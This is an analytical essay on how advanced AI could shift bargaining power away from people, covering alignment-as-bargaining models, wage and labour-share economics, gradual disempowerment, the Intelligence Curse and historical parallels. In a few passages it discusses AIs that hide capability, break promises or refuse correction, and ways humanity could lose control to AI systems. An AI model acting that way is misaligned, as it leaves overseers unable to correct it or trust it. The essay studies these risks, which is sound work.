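With h = 0.1, a capability of 10 requires alignment above 1/1.63 = 0.61, and a capability of 1,000 requires alignment above 100/100.63 = 0.99. At least these levels are needed however the two sides settle the bargain. If the AI has all the bargaining power, the requirements rise to 0.73 and 0.996.

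An alignment of 0.99 has no meaning by itself because the number depends on the units used for the two payoffs. Mohseni makes the more general claim that the required alignment approaches 1 as capability grows, whatever the units. This claim assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that as the AI becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to it relative to its value to people. An AI that computes digits of pi could always use another power station, but one that runs a city's trams could not, unless running trams were a means to a larger goal.

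The results depend heavily on whether the value of the AI's goal grows with its capability. When it did, 42 per cent of Mohseni's combinations required an alignment between 0.9 and 0.9999, whereas none required as much as 0.9 when it did not. For the AIs with the most independence, bargaining power and ability to harm people, the median requirement was 0.98 if the value grew and 0.51 if it did not.

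Alignment with a measurable stand-in for people's welfare counts for less than alignment with their welfare itself. If an AI has an alignment of 0.9, but only half of what it is aligned with tracks people's true payoff, it bargains like an AI with an alignment of 0.82. User ratings are one such stand-in, and Anthropic's study of chatbot conversations found that people often rated potentially disempowering conversations highly.

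Mohseni assumes that more capable AI will be more independent, bargain harder, harm people more easily and be harmed less by what people can do to it. The basic model treats people as one party and AI as another, and considers one bargain at a time. Extensions of the model cover AIs that break promises or hide their capability, and uncaring variants that spread faster than caring ones.

### Wages and the cost of computing

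Economists reach a similar result without threats or bargaining. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes a competitive economy in which computers can do all useful work with a finite amount of computing, and the supply of computing keeps growing. No employer will then pay a worker more than the value of the computing that could replace them. If the computing needed to do an hour of a translator's work could otherwise produce $15 worth of goods, the translator cannot earn more than $15 an hour, however rich the economy becomes.

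Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Energy production and science may be bottlenecks, while hospitality and live performance may be supplementary. In the long run machines do all kinds of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only where they earn too little to make replacing them worthwhile.

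Labour's share of national income can then be no more than

H / (Q + H)

where Q is the computing that exists and H is the computing needed to replicate all human work. Suppose replicating each of eight billion people takes 10^16 operations per second, which is within the range Restrepo cites for a human brain. H is then 8 × 10^25. Labour's share could be at most a half once Q reached the same level, and about one per cent once Q was a hundred times as large. If a job takes much less computing than a whole brain, the share will fall sooner.

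Wages need not be low just because workers receive a small share of income. Restrepo argues that total wages would be higher than in an economy without AI. If some workers moved to an AI-free zone, they could reproduce the old economy, with its old wages. In an efficient market, this move couldn't raise total output, so these workers must already produce and earn at least as much outside the zone. The argument fails if people and machines compete for another scarce resource, such as land, because the zone would have to outbid the users of AI for it. In Mohseni's terms, the option of moving to the zone keeps people's disagreement point as high as their baseline, and competition for land lowers it.

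Even if wages hold up, workers lose leverage. Restrepo observes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but that in the economy he describes "we would not be missed". A general strike there would cost employers very little.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows that workers can stop being scarce before machines can do everything. In the model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. At first people do only what machines cannot, and their work is scarce. Let K be the amount of work machines can supply and L the amount people can. Once machines can do a fraction K/(K + L) of all tasks, the tasks only people can do no longer occupy everyone. Some people have to do tasks that machines can also do, and competition brings everybody's wage down to what a machine earns.

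In one example, K is ten times L, and plenty of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another. The wage starts at 1 and reaches 2.4 when machines can do half of the tasks. It peaks at about 6.8 when they can do slightly more than 80 per cent, then falls back to 1 by the time they can do 91 per cent. High wages are therefore poor evidence that workers' leverage will last.

The timing depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment, because more machines make the remaining human tasks scarcer. In Korinek and Suh's simulation of slow automation, in which machines take over one per cent of the remaining tasks each year, wages rise indefinitely. If machines can do every task within 20 years, or within five, wages collapse before the process is complete. With their parameters, the wage starts at about 1.4 and ends at 0.5, while output goes on to grow by 18 per cent a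 year. In another scenario, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of human work, and wages collapse but begin to recover after about nine years. If a fixed resource such as minerals or land receives a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years even when automation is slow.

Restrepo appears to disagree with Korinek and Suh about whether workers end up poorer because the two papers start from different points. Restrepo compares workers' position with an economy that has no computing. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, full automation also leaves the wage where it would be without machines, but the wage falls to that level from a higher one, because machines that could do only some of the tasks had already raised it.

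### Comparative advantage

The economics writer Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, reposted with clarifications in 2026) that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything. In his example, a unit of computing can power an AI doctor for an hour-long appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. The same computing could instead do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Using it to replace the human doctor would gain $800 in medicine but lose $2,000 in engineering, so the human keeps the job.

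This works only while engineering is the better use of computing. If computing becomes so plentiful that another unit adds just 900 dollars in engineering, it pays to run AI doctors too. Replacing the human doctor takes a fifth of a unit, so she can then earn no more than 180 dollars. If a unit's earnings fall to 100 dollars, the limit on her pay falls to 20 dollars.

Smith replies that no amount of computing makes comparative advantage irrelevant. As more AI makes society richer, demand for its best uses rises, and so does the value lost by using it elsewhere. Restrepo thinks this specialisation would not last. If AI did only engineering and people did only medicine, engineering would keep expanding while medicine did not, and an economy that needs both would gain by moving some AI into medicine. In his model, the value of an extra unit of computing eventually settles at a fixed level, which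 limits wages. The two therefore disagree about whether the best use of an extra unit keeps becoming more valuable as computing grows.

Smith's argument also requires a limit on AI that does not limit people. Computing power is such a limit, but energy is not, because people need it too. If owners could turn any amount of energy into more computing, they might bid up the price of energy until others could not afford food. He thinks this is unlikely soon, because chip factories are a tighter limit and their cost has doubled about every four years. But his 2026 introduction calls for laws to stop data centres taking too much of the land and energy that people need.

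Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any given level, as the forum post *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, explores how far wages could fall. Mohseni makes the same point in terms of shares. If people add three per cent to what the AI can produce, trade with them is still worthwhile, but the AI will give up no more than three per cent of its resources for it. People who need ten per cent to be as well off as before will then be worse off.

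### Competition, growth and law

If rival AIs competed for people's help, people's share might rise, but no AI would offer more than people add to its output, 1 − θ. If the AIs were 95 per cent independent, people's share could rise to five per cent at most, half of what they need in the example. AIs that are copies of one model, or that one company runs, might not compete at all.

Economic growth could greatly reduce the share of resources needed to support people. If AI made resources a hundred times as productive, people would need only a hundredth of them to match their old standard of living, and exchange could protect them until the AI's independence reached 0.99. A fully independent AI that was indifferent to people would still gain by taking the last hundredth. Growth helps more if the AI cares somewhat about people. If productivity in human hands rises from 10 to 1,000 along with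 the AI's capability, the lower bound on alignment stays at 0.61 instead of climbing to 0.99. Mohseni doubts that productivity would rise so far, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts only up to a point.

An AI that no longer needs people might leave them alone. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) proposes giving AIs rights to own property and make contracts, so that they can pursue their goals by trading. In the comments on the essay, Steven Byrnes objected that a bargain between people and selfish AIs could amount to extortion, with terms that would get worse for people as they had less to offer. Barnett answered that as people lose influence they become easier to harm, but harming them also becomes less useful. Hunter-gatherers, for example, rarely obstruct anyone's plans today.

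People kill wild animals without meaning to when they clear forests or build roads. Barnett gave three reasons to expect AIs to treat humans better than that. Humans can negotiate and make agreements. AIs may support norms that protect weaker agents, because newer systems will one day outclass them too. And people may enhance their own abilities. Byrnes replied that such norms would have to be enforced if AIs had no inner motive to follow them. Barnett also expects AI to create so much wealth that people would be better off than if AI had never existed, though he acknowledges that he has not fully defended this.

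Mohseni agrees that if the AI takes nothing that people have, their disagreement point equals their baseline and they lose nothing. But an AI can harm people without attacking them, by outbidding them for land and energy. People may also want the power to correct an AI, and even an AI with limited goals has a reason to refuse. The more effective the oversight, the more the AI has to care about people to accept it. One version of the model assumes that people value this control as much as consumption and that the AI would otherwise fully achieve its goal. In that version, the AI needs an alignment of at least 0.29 to accept a 20 per cent chance of correction, and at least 0.62 to accept an 80 per cent chance.

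Law could protect people even from an AI that does not care about them. In Barnett's example, an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible, and can own property, does better by buying and making them openly than by stealing them and risking deactivation. He presents this as an argument about AIs of roughly human ability. For much stronger ones, the penalty, like the sabotage described earlier, has to grow with their output. If the police and judges who impose it are AIs, people's safety depends on how much those AIs care about them, and if the restraint is inside the AI itself, it is a form of alignment.

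If AI remains a tool, the law has to restrain the AI's owners, and α becomes the weight those owners give to everyone else. States already restrain companies that are far stronger than their customers, partly because companies rely on courts to enforce contracts and on police to protect property. Owners who could do both themselves would have less reason to submit to the state.

### Who controls the chokepoint

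Suppose two identical villages could each maintain the data centre, and each would have 40 tonnes without the contract. If one asks for 70, the other can win the contract by asking for 69. They will keep undercutting each other until they reach 40, even if the data centre is worthless without maintenance. Mohseni proves that this holds for any number of identical suppliers: each gets only its disagreement payoff, however much the AI depends on what they sell. The villages could avoid this by bargaining jointly, because the company would then have to deal with them or go without maintenance.

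Leverage belongs to whoever controls a chokepoint, an input that the other side needs and cannot get elsewhere. AI depends on electricians, but seldom on any particular one. Owners need workers and customers, but can usually replace any one of them. A firm that controls a large part of the supply of AI chips or data centres is much harder to replace.

Mohseni illustrates the difference with an elite of five per cent of the population that controls what the AI depends on. In this example, AI has made resources ten times as productive and has a capability of 100, and the elite has more than twice the bargaining power of everyone else. If bargaining fails, the elite loses a fifth of its old payoff and the rest lose four-fifths of theirs. The elite stays above its baseline without any alignment until independence reaches 0.92. To stay above theirs, the rest need an alignment of 0.81 when independence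 is only 0.5, and 0.96 when it is 0.9. The population average can therefore look good while most people are worse off than before AI.

The gap in this example comes from the assumptions about bargaining power and the cost of failure. When Mohseni gave the rest of the population the same values as the elite for both, the population needed no alignment at an independence of 0.5. Organisation can therefore matter a great deal while AI still depends on people, because a union or a coalition of suppliers is harder to undercut than members acting separately. It matters less as independence rises, because the AI has less to lose from a joint refusal.

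Some proposals for governing AI rely on control over chips and data centres. That control gives leverage over AI to whichever companies or governments hold it. Whether everyone else benefits depends on how the holders treat them, which Mohseni calls "the alignment question, asked of people". Restrepo suggests either paying everyone an income from the gains or treating computing as a public resource and sharing its returns. An income that the owners or the state could stop paying would make people richer without giving them leverage. A share in control of the computing would give them leverage if it let them withhold something the owners needed.

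## Tracing the effects on wages, government and culture

Employers need staff, governments need taxpayers and broadcasters need an audience, so each has a practical reason to treat people well. In *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this reason will fade if AI can replace people in those roles. They call the resulting loss of influence gradual disempowerment.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

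A guide from a careers charity, 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, divides the argument into six claims. In brief:

1. Economies, states and other large social systems mostly serve human interests today.
2. Votes and consumer choices help to keep them that way, but so does their reliance on human labour and thought.
3. Systems that rely on AI instead will serve people less well.
4. AI may win people's roles anyway, partly because it pursues its instructions more ruthlessly, and this could make the systems serve people even worse.
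5. A system that stops serving people can pull others after it, as rich companies do when they influence governments.
6. People could therefore lose influence over all of these systems, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case die out.

The argument still applies if every AI system does what its operator asks. A bank that employs human traders loses business to one that uses AI, so it switches too. The first banks to switch do well, and nobody there feels any loss of power. Later, a board may try to overrule its AI and see the share price fall because the AI had the better business strategy. If profit has by then become a poor guide to what is good for people, the board will find it expensive to put people's good first.

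*Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, asks when humans were ever in control. 80,000 Hours accepts that societies start wars and pollute, but points out that people have become more numerous, richer and longer-lived. The argument requires only that AI could reverse this progress, not that humans were ever in control.

It is hard to tell how much of people's good treatment depends on their being needed and how much on votes, law and habit. Few pensioners work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care, partly because pensioners vote and younger people have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Being needed is therefore not people's only protection. But workers pay for much of what pensioners receive, and no country has yet had to support almost its whole population as it supports pensioners.

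### What people supply and what could replace it

| System | What people supply now | What could replace it | Feedback that weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour, management, household spending | AI workers and managers, purchases by companies | Firms pay and train people because they need staff, and make what people want because wages buy it |
| State | Taxes, soldiers, officials | Taxes on AI companies, autonomous weapons, automated administration | Governments educate people and listen to them because a productive, cooperative population funds and defends the state |
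| Culture | Writing, art, teaching, companionship | AI-made content, AI companions, exchanges between machines | Customs that make people unproductive tend to lose out |

The economic feedback works through spending as well as wages. If AI companies replace households as the main buyers, investors will build fewer homes and supermarkets and more power stations and chip factories, even if nobody wants households to go without.

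David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, explained the political feedback in an interview with Rob Wiblin in August 2025. He thinks Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed productive workers and capable armies. In his words, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He expects AI advisers to make politicians better at representing voters at first. He thinks voters who fear for their jobs will then elect candidates who promise to keep humans in charge, but that those candidates won't be able to slow automation without putting the country at a disadvantage.

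Culture is also subject to feedback, though less obviously, because a custom that stopped people from working or raising children would normally weaken the society that adopted it. If machines did the work, that society could keep growing. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a sceptical response to the paper, accepts this point but argues that people would still choose what to watch and read, that those whom AI exploited would visibly do badly, and that others would copy the people who were flourishing.

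That correction works only if people notice the harm. Potentially disempowering conversations received high ratings in Anthropic's study, so consumer approval may be a weak check on AI-made culture, at least in the short run.

### A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits

People normally use one system to correct another. When wages fall, voters can ask the government to redistribute income. When the government ignores them, they can strike, protest or go to the press. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI will weaken all these remedies at once. Public finance shows how that could happen.

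Suppose a government raises 100 units of revenue a year, 80 from taxes on people's wages and spending and 20 from taxes on companies. A training programme would cost five units and add 20 to people's wages. If the government collects 40 per cent of the increase, it gets eight units back, so even a finance minister who didn't care about the trainees would fund the programme.

AI then takes over most of the work. People now provide 20 units of revenue and AI companies provide 80. The same programme adds only two units to wages and returns 0.8, for a net cost of 4.2. The government no longer has a financial motive to pay for it, though it may still do so out of kindness or to win votes.

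Workers can no longer put much pressure on the government by withholding their labour. A general strike that halved what people paid in tax would once have cost the government 40 units, but would now cost 10. If the largest AI company pays 30 units in tax and threatens to move abroad, its departure would cost the government three times as much as the strike. The government therefore has more reason to listen to the company, which asks for lower taxes and fewer limits on automation. If the government agrees, people lose more of their income and have less money to spend on their own campaigns.

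The loss then extends to culture. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to give states unprecedented influence over what people believe and do, which could make it harder for opponents to organise. A government that no longer needs a well-informed workforce has less reason to refrain from using that influence.

Duvenaud also thinks that if 30 or 40 per cent of the population had no job and plenty of time to block roads, a state that tolerated today's forms of protest would collapse, so governments would restrict them. In the past, governments had to let people move about freely so they could get to work. Wiblin objected that people with more time and AI assistants might be more powerful activists than ever, and Duvenaud replied that this is why governments would crack down.

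Several things could interrupt this sequence. A government at risk of losing the next election may be willing to pay 4.2 units for a popular training programme. The AI company may find it hard to leave if its data centres and power supply are in the country. Several countries could also agree on a minimum tax. The example therefore shows that people would lose a financial means of influencing the state and would have to rely more on their other means, which could still be effective.

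### The Intelligence Curse

Drago and Laine (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Intelligence Curse* by looking at the incentives of the powerful. They argue that governments and companies look after people because people bring in money, as taxes or profits, and can threaten the powerful with votes or revolt. AI that replaces labour removes the financial incentive. It may also weaken the threat, because surveillance and cheap autonomous drones would make revolts easier to detect and defeat. The title refers to the "resource curse", the idea that governments that depend on revenue from oil or minerals have little reason to invest in their people.

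A common reply is that people will always prefer humans in some jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine agree that parents may want human teachers, but doubt that anyone powerful will have a reason to fund the schools. Parents without wages could not pay for them either. Companies could meanwhile trade land, energy, chips and robots with one another, so the economy could keep growing without many human customers.

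*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that Drago and Laine's series partly reworks, counts factories and data centres as "capital", as well as money. It is mainly about humanity's collective position and the chance of social change, rather than inequality between individuals.

The two arguments differ over what happens to the owners of AI. Drago and Laine argue that the owners stop needing everyone else and take most of the gains. Kulveit and colleagues think competition could eventually disempower the owners too, because they would have to hand decisions to AI to keep up. If public services shrank while the heads of AI companies could still overrule their systems whenever they liked, that would support *The Intelligence Curse*. If those executives could no longer overrule the systems without losing their companies, that would support Kulveit and colleagues'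 broader argument.

The remedies also differ. Drago and Laine want institutions strong enough to control the new wealth for the public, and an economy that keeps human work central. They think democracy is probably necessary. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest stronger democratic processes, along with taxes on AI revenue and AI delegates that represent people's interests. But they think nobody has a concrete, workable plan yet, and that making each AI system obey its designers will not be enough.

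*The Intelligence Curse* is weakest where it treats governments as if they mainly seek revenue, because elected governments already pay for the care of people who will never work. Its strongest point is that this spending is easier to defend when most voters also fund the state.

### Whether owning capital protects people

People who own the machines could live on the income the machines produce. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AIs receive no wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs are paid, competition between easily copied systems may push their pay down to the cost of running them. Governments could also tax that pay at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people.

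The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that ownership would preserve people's economic power, even if humanity started out owning all the capital and everyone obeyed the law. He points to the landed aristocracy, which lost its dominance during the Industrial Revolution despite owning most of the capital, and gives several reasons to expect the same to happen to humanity.

Owners of existing capital aren't guaranteed a share of the new kinds of capital that technology creates. Investors can't easily buy a share of everything, because much of the growth happens in young companies that are closed to outsiders. AIs that trade on their own account could keep some of the value they create, since investors would not understand the business well enough to claim it all. Whoever runs a company usually knows far more about it than its shareholders do, so if AIs run it, shareholders may own it but have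 little say in what it does.

Millidge argues that even a small leak of value to AIs would compound. Suppose total wealth doubles in each period and people start with all of it. People keep half of the new wealth that their capital produces and AIs get the other half, while AIs keep everything their own capital produces. Neither side spends anything. People's wealth then grows by half in each period, so after ten periods they are 58 times as rich as at the start but own less than 6 per cent of the total.

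How quickly people lose share depends on the size of the leak. If AIs got only 1 per cent of the new wealth from people's capital, people would still own 95 per cent after ten doublings. Their share would fall to half only after 138 doublings, which is more than any plausible economy would go through. Millidge thinks the share of new value that goes to existing owners is probably below half today, but much of the rest goes to other people. Humanity as a whole loses share only if AIs gain it.

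Taxing everything AIs earn and paying the proceeds to people could stop the decline in the human share. In the same example, with half of the new wealth leaking, a 50 per cent tax would hold that share at two-thirds, and a 10 per cent tax would hold it at about 18 per cent. The dispute then becomes political, because the tax protects people only while a government is willing and able to collect it.

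Millidge expects people's political power to outlast their economic power, and thinks welfare states might pass on much of the new wealth. He also sees little direct commercial reason to build AIs that pursue their own interests over long periods. He proposes preventing AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially.

In a LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, a defender of the paper said that he had little idea what the companies he held shares in were doing, and that many chief executives did not understand much of what went on in theirs. A critic answered that shareholders get the profits anyway, so if AI ran the companies, they could still become rich and spend the money as they chose. The critic could not construct a concrete story in which everyone loses, including shareholders and corrupt politicians, and asked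 for one.

Shareholding would protect far fewer people than that reply may suggest. Most Americans own few shares directly, if any, according to a post on the Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2025), and institutional investors and the advisers who guide their votes hold much of the voting power. Share ownership is therefore a much better reason to expect that some humans will keep power than that ordinary people will.

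*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts this and expects power to concentrate among capital owners, executives and officials. It guesses that outcomes in which all humans lose power even though engineers have solved technical alignment are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The few dozen people who control the leading companies and states would have truthful AI assistants to warn them if competition was about to ruin them all, and they would be few enough to coordinate.

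A warning helps only those who want to hear it. One participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested that an AI which satisfies people's preferences will not make them wiser. Someone may want a secure future but also want to protect a cherished belief or avoid a difficult change. An assistant that faithfully serves the more immediate wish can leave the person worse off. This objection also applies to executives and presidents, which is a reason to doubt that coordination would be easy but does not show that it would fail.

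### When people are richer but weaker

In the example of the leak, people end up 58 times as rich but own a small fraction of the economy. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, discussing the paper, argued that such an outcome need not be bad, because one side can gain without the other losing. The commenter added that AIs may also have interests that count morally, which a judgement that considers only humans would leave out.

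Duvenaud argues that people would be insecure. He expects the average person to benefit at first, possibly for a long time, as goods and services become cheaper and better. The danger comes later, once the machine economy has doubled so many times that something basic, such as land or energy, becomes scarce.

Suppose a family spends a tenth of its income on rent for the land it lives on. Over time, its income rises tenfold, but the rent rises a hundredfold because machines can put the land to profitable use. The rent now takes all of the family's income, though its living standards would have improved for most of that time.

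Owning the land would protect the family from rent but not from a change in the law. Duvenaud imagines a future government that considers a family selfish for living on an acre of land, because the same resources could support millions of digital minds. He compares people in this position to a "useless head of state" who nominally presides over an economy they don't understand. He admits that he can't decisively explain why people wouldn't keep receiving a small rent forever.

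Dependence on a basic income could also divide people. Today one person can usually get richer by producing more, without taking from a neighbour. If everyone lives on payments from a fixed fund, more for one household means less for another, and each has a reason to argue that the other's way of life deserves less support. Duvenaud acknowledges that this changes if people can persuade the government to enlarge the fund.

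The insecurity argument answers the claim that rising incomes are enough, but it doesn't settle how to weigh the interests of AIs. Duvenaud thinks people should keep the power to decide. If they later concluded that a civilisation of digital minds would be wonderful, they could still choose to create one. Someone who believes that AIs already have strong moral claims may object that this lets people decide a question in which they have a stake.

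### What the recent evidence shows

American workers are receiving a record low share of income. Their share was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) uses a broader measure, by which wages and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. It puts 2026 on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers get less than half. The two measures are defined differently, so the gap between them does not represent a fall from one quarter to the next.

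Labour's share of business income has fallen, which fits the argument, but most of the fall came too early for generative AI to have caused it. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the share was 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010. If it was in that range when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the fall since 1960 had already happened.

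The cause of the rest is uncertain. Economists disagree about how much of the long decline comes from weaker bargaining power, automation or changes in how businesses record income, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026). If businesses have reclassified some income, part of the decline may not be a loss to workers. If weaker bargaining power is the main cause, workers have lost influence, but AI may have had little to do with it.

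Workers' pay can also rise while their share of national income falls. If national income rises from 100 to 110 while labour's share falls from 53 to 51 per cent, workers' total income still rises by about 6 per cent. The Forum commenter found this combination of absolute gain and relative loss acceptable, but Duvenaud finds it dangerous.

Evidence on jobs gives the argument less support so far. In a November speech covered in Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said that AI had displaced relatively few workers and that there was even evidence of it increasing demand and adding jobs. If AI were already making workers unnecessary across the economy, displacement should be easier to find. But Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that would happen as AI improves, so its absence today is only mild evidence against their argument.

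Entry-level work may be an exception. Barr saw signs that AI was substituting for labour in some sectors, especially for younger and less experienced workers. That fits the argument, since juniors often do the routine tasks that AI learns first. But firms also tend to cut junior hiring when business slows, so a fall in vacancies alone isn't enough to establish the cause. Comparing young workers in jobs that AI can do with those in jobs it can't would be more informative. If AI is the cause, the effects may last, because firms that stop training beginners will have fewer experienced people in ten years.

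Barr thought much would depend on competition. If AI becomes cheap and widely available, small businesses could gain skills they could never afford before. If a few companies dominate, more income will go to their owners. Marginal Revolution also argues against the fear of concentrated ownership, noting how cheaply people were copying the Chinese model DeepSeek. However, running cheap copies still requires computing power.

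Government finances do not yet look like those in the example. Drago and Laine report that in 2022 taxes on companies of every kind provided, on average, 11.5 per cent of revenue in OECD countries, most of which are rich democracies. Most states therefore still had a strong financial interest in people who work and spend. Drago and Laine suggest watching for revenue to shift towards AI companies as a sign that the curse has begun.

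Voters also appear to retain some influence. Reuters reported that a backlash against the rapid construction of AI infrastructure helped decide the American midterm elections of November 2026. This is evidence against any claim that people have already lost their political voice. Duvenaud's prediction is about what happens next, and the test is whether politicians who promised to restrain AI change policy to do so.

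Reliance on AI in public administration is harder to judge from how many officials use it. An official who drafts letters with a chatbot may keep full authority over every decision, while a single automated system for assigning benefits could leave a whole department unable to explain or change its own rules. The British government abandoned its exam-grading algorithm in 2020, which is slight evidence that officials can take back control. But the algorithm was new, and teachers' own grades were available to replace it. A harder test would be for a department to run a service for a month without an AI system it had relied on for ten years.

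## Checking the argument against earlier technologies

Warnings that people will lose influence once machines can do their work rest on the historical claim that power goes to those whom others need and those who can afford the decisive tools. Railways, power looms, oil wells and tractors each changed who needed whom, so their effects offer a partial test of this claim.

### Weapons and political rights

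Ten weeks after Hiroshima, George Orwell (1945), in *You and the Atom Bomb*, argued that the most urgent question about the new weapon was how difficult it was to make. He proposed that, with some exceptions, ages tend towards despotism when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. By this rule, tanks, battleships and bombers favour the state, while muskets, rifles and hand grenades favour its opponents. Orwell thought the musket had made the American and French revolutions possible because people could make it almost anywhere. The rifle was cheap and easy to smuggle, so Boers, Bulgars and Moroccans could fight for their independence, sometimes successfully.

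The atomic bomb required an industrial effort that only three or four countries could manage. Orwell expected two or three super-states to acquire it, tacitly agree not to use it on one another, and rule everyone else through a "peace that is no peace". He thought the people they ruled would lose all power to revolt.

Orwell was right about the stand-off but wrong about the subject peoples. Most European colonies became independent within 30 years. France left Algeria in 1962, two years after testing its first bomb. *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) points out that Orwell also didn't consider what would happen if a super-state collapsed. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads when it broke up in 1991. In Dahl's terms, the bomb has a narrow scope. It can deter an invasion, but it is nearly useless for making a population work, pay taxes or stay in a union. Cheap surveillance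 and autonomous drones would have a much wider scope.

It is unclear how Orwell's rule applies to AI, because a model can be very expensive to train but costs almost nothing to copy. Running one copy of an open-weight model is cheap, like owning a rifle, but running a million copies at once is expensive, more like owning a battleship.

Weapons also affect how many people a state needs to fight for it. A government that needs millions of soldiers may have to offer them something in return, such as the vote. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) investigates what made such armies possible. It uses data on 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000 and analyses 443 cases, each covering one country in one year of war.

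Before railways, a large army had to live off the land it crossed, and Napoleon's troops had to keep moving partly to avoid starving. Onorato and colleagues date the change to 1859, when France used railways in its Italian campaign. After that year, wartime armies averaged about two million more men than before, and the share of the population in uniform was 2.1 percentage points higher. After 1970, when precise missiles let states strike from a distance, the share fell by 2.0 points, almost back to its old level. The researchers found no comparable jump across the great powers after the French Revolution, to which many scholars had traced the mass army.

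The researchers argue that railways led to bigger armies, rather than states building more railways because they wanted big armies. They say governments expecting a war tended to nationalise their railways but, with a few exceptions, did not lay more track. They also compare Britain's army with its navy, which had much less use for trains. Between 1813 and 1917 the army grew by 1,231 per cent and the navy by just over 150 per cent. The evidence on missiles is weaker, because the link between missiles and army size disappears if both world wars are left out.

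The evidence so far concerns the size of armies, and the link to rights is looser. Onorato and colleagues note that states have often given the people who fight equal standing with other groups. A few countries adopted universal suffrage around the First World War, and in China in the 1940s the communists abolished landlords' privileges in the areas where they recruited. The Chinese case shows that equal rights need not be democratic rights. They also treat democracy as a possible cause of mobilisation, and find that democracies put about 1.3 percentage points more of their population in uniform. Governments may grant rights because they need soldiers, or they may find soldiers more easily where people already have rights.

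Political rights survived after armies shrank, even though the need for soldiers may have helped to create those rights. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and the men it no longer called up kept their votes. Many other countries became democracies over the next two decades. But governments still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers, so this period does not show whether rights would survive if governments no longer needed people in any of these roles.

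### Wages in the Industrial Revolution

British workers were in a strong position before the factories came. Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, estimates that output per worker rose by half between 1620 and 1770, and most wages rose too. By the late eighteenth century English wages were among the highest in the world. Demand for workers had made labour expensive, which gave employers a reason to invent machines that needed less of it.

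In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) reports that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, but real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent to about half, while capital's share rose from 20 per cent to over 40. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Over the whole 120 years, output per worker grew 2.8-fold and wages 2.5-fold, so wages had nearly caught up by 1900, though few of those who had worked through the first 60 years lived to see it.

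Some workers fared much worse than the average. Handloom weavers did well at first because machine spinning made their yarn cheaper (MIT Stone Center, 2026), but their wages and working conditions deteriorated once factories had power looms. The economist David Ricardo had believed that machinery was bound to help workers, and what happened to the weavers changed his mind. Cotton became one of Britain's largest industries, but weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024).

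Historians still argue about the size of the gap. Gregory Clark believes that wages grew faster, and output more slowly, than Allen's sources imply, which would make workers the winners. Allen finds neither of Clark's series convincing. *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020), which used newer data, also found that output per worker grew faster than the buying power of earnings. That gap alone does not prove that employers took a larger share. If bread becomes more expensive while cloth becomes cheaper, a weaver's wage can remain the same share of the value of the cloth produced and still buy less food.

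The recovery has several explanations. Some scholars blame the pause on bad luck: poor harvests, the Napoleonic Wars, and the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain until 1846. Allen thinks growth itself caused the pause. The new machines raised the demand for capital and with it the rate of profit, and factory owners reinvested much of what they earned. By about mid-century they had built enough capital to match the new technology, and from then on wages rose with output.

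Acemoglu and Johnson give more weight to the kind of technology and to workers' power. They argue that automation raises wages only if it comes with new tasks for people, or if other industries hire enough people. Even then, wages are unlikely to rise when workers cannot push for a share of the gains. Their book *Power and Progress* (2023) makes the same case using a thousand years of history.

The order of events suggests that demand for labour came first. Real wages grew by 0.86 per cent a year between 1830 and 1860, when few working men could vote. Parliament gave the vote to many of them in 1867 and to more in 1884, and wages grew by 1.61 per cent a year between 1860 and 1900. Votes can hardly have started the recovery, though votes and unions may have sustained it.

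Both accounts of the recovery depend on work that machines could not do. A new railway needed drivers, clerks and engineers, so investment made workers scarcer. If AI lets an owner staff a new railway with machines, further investment might not make workers scarcer, and they would have to get their share by political means alone.

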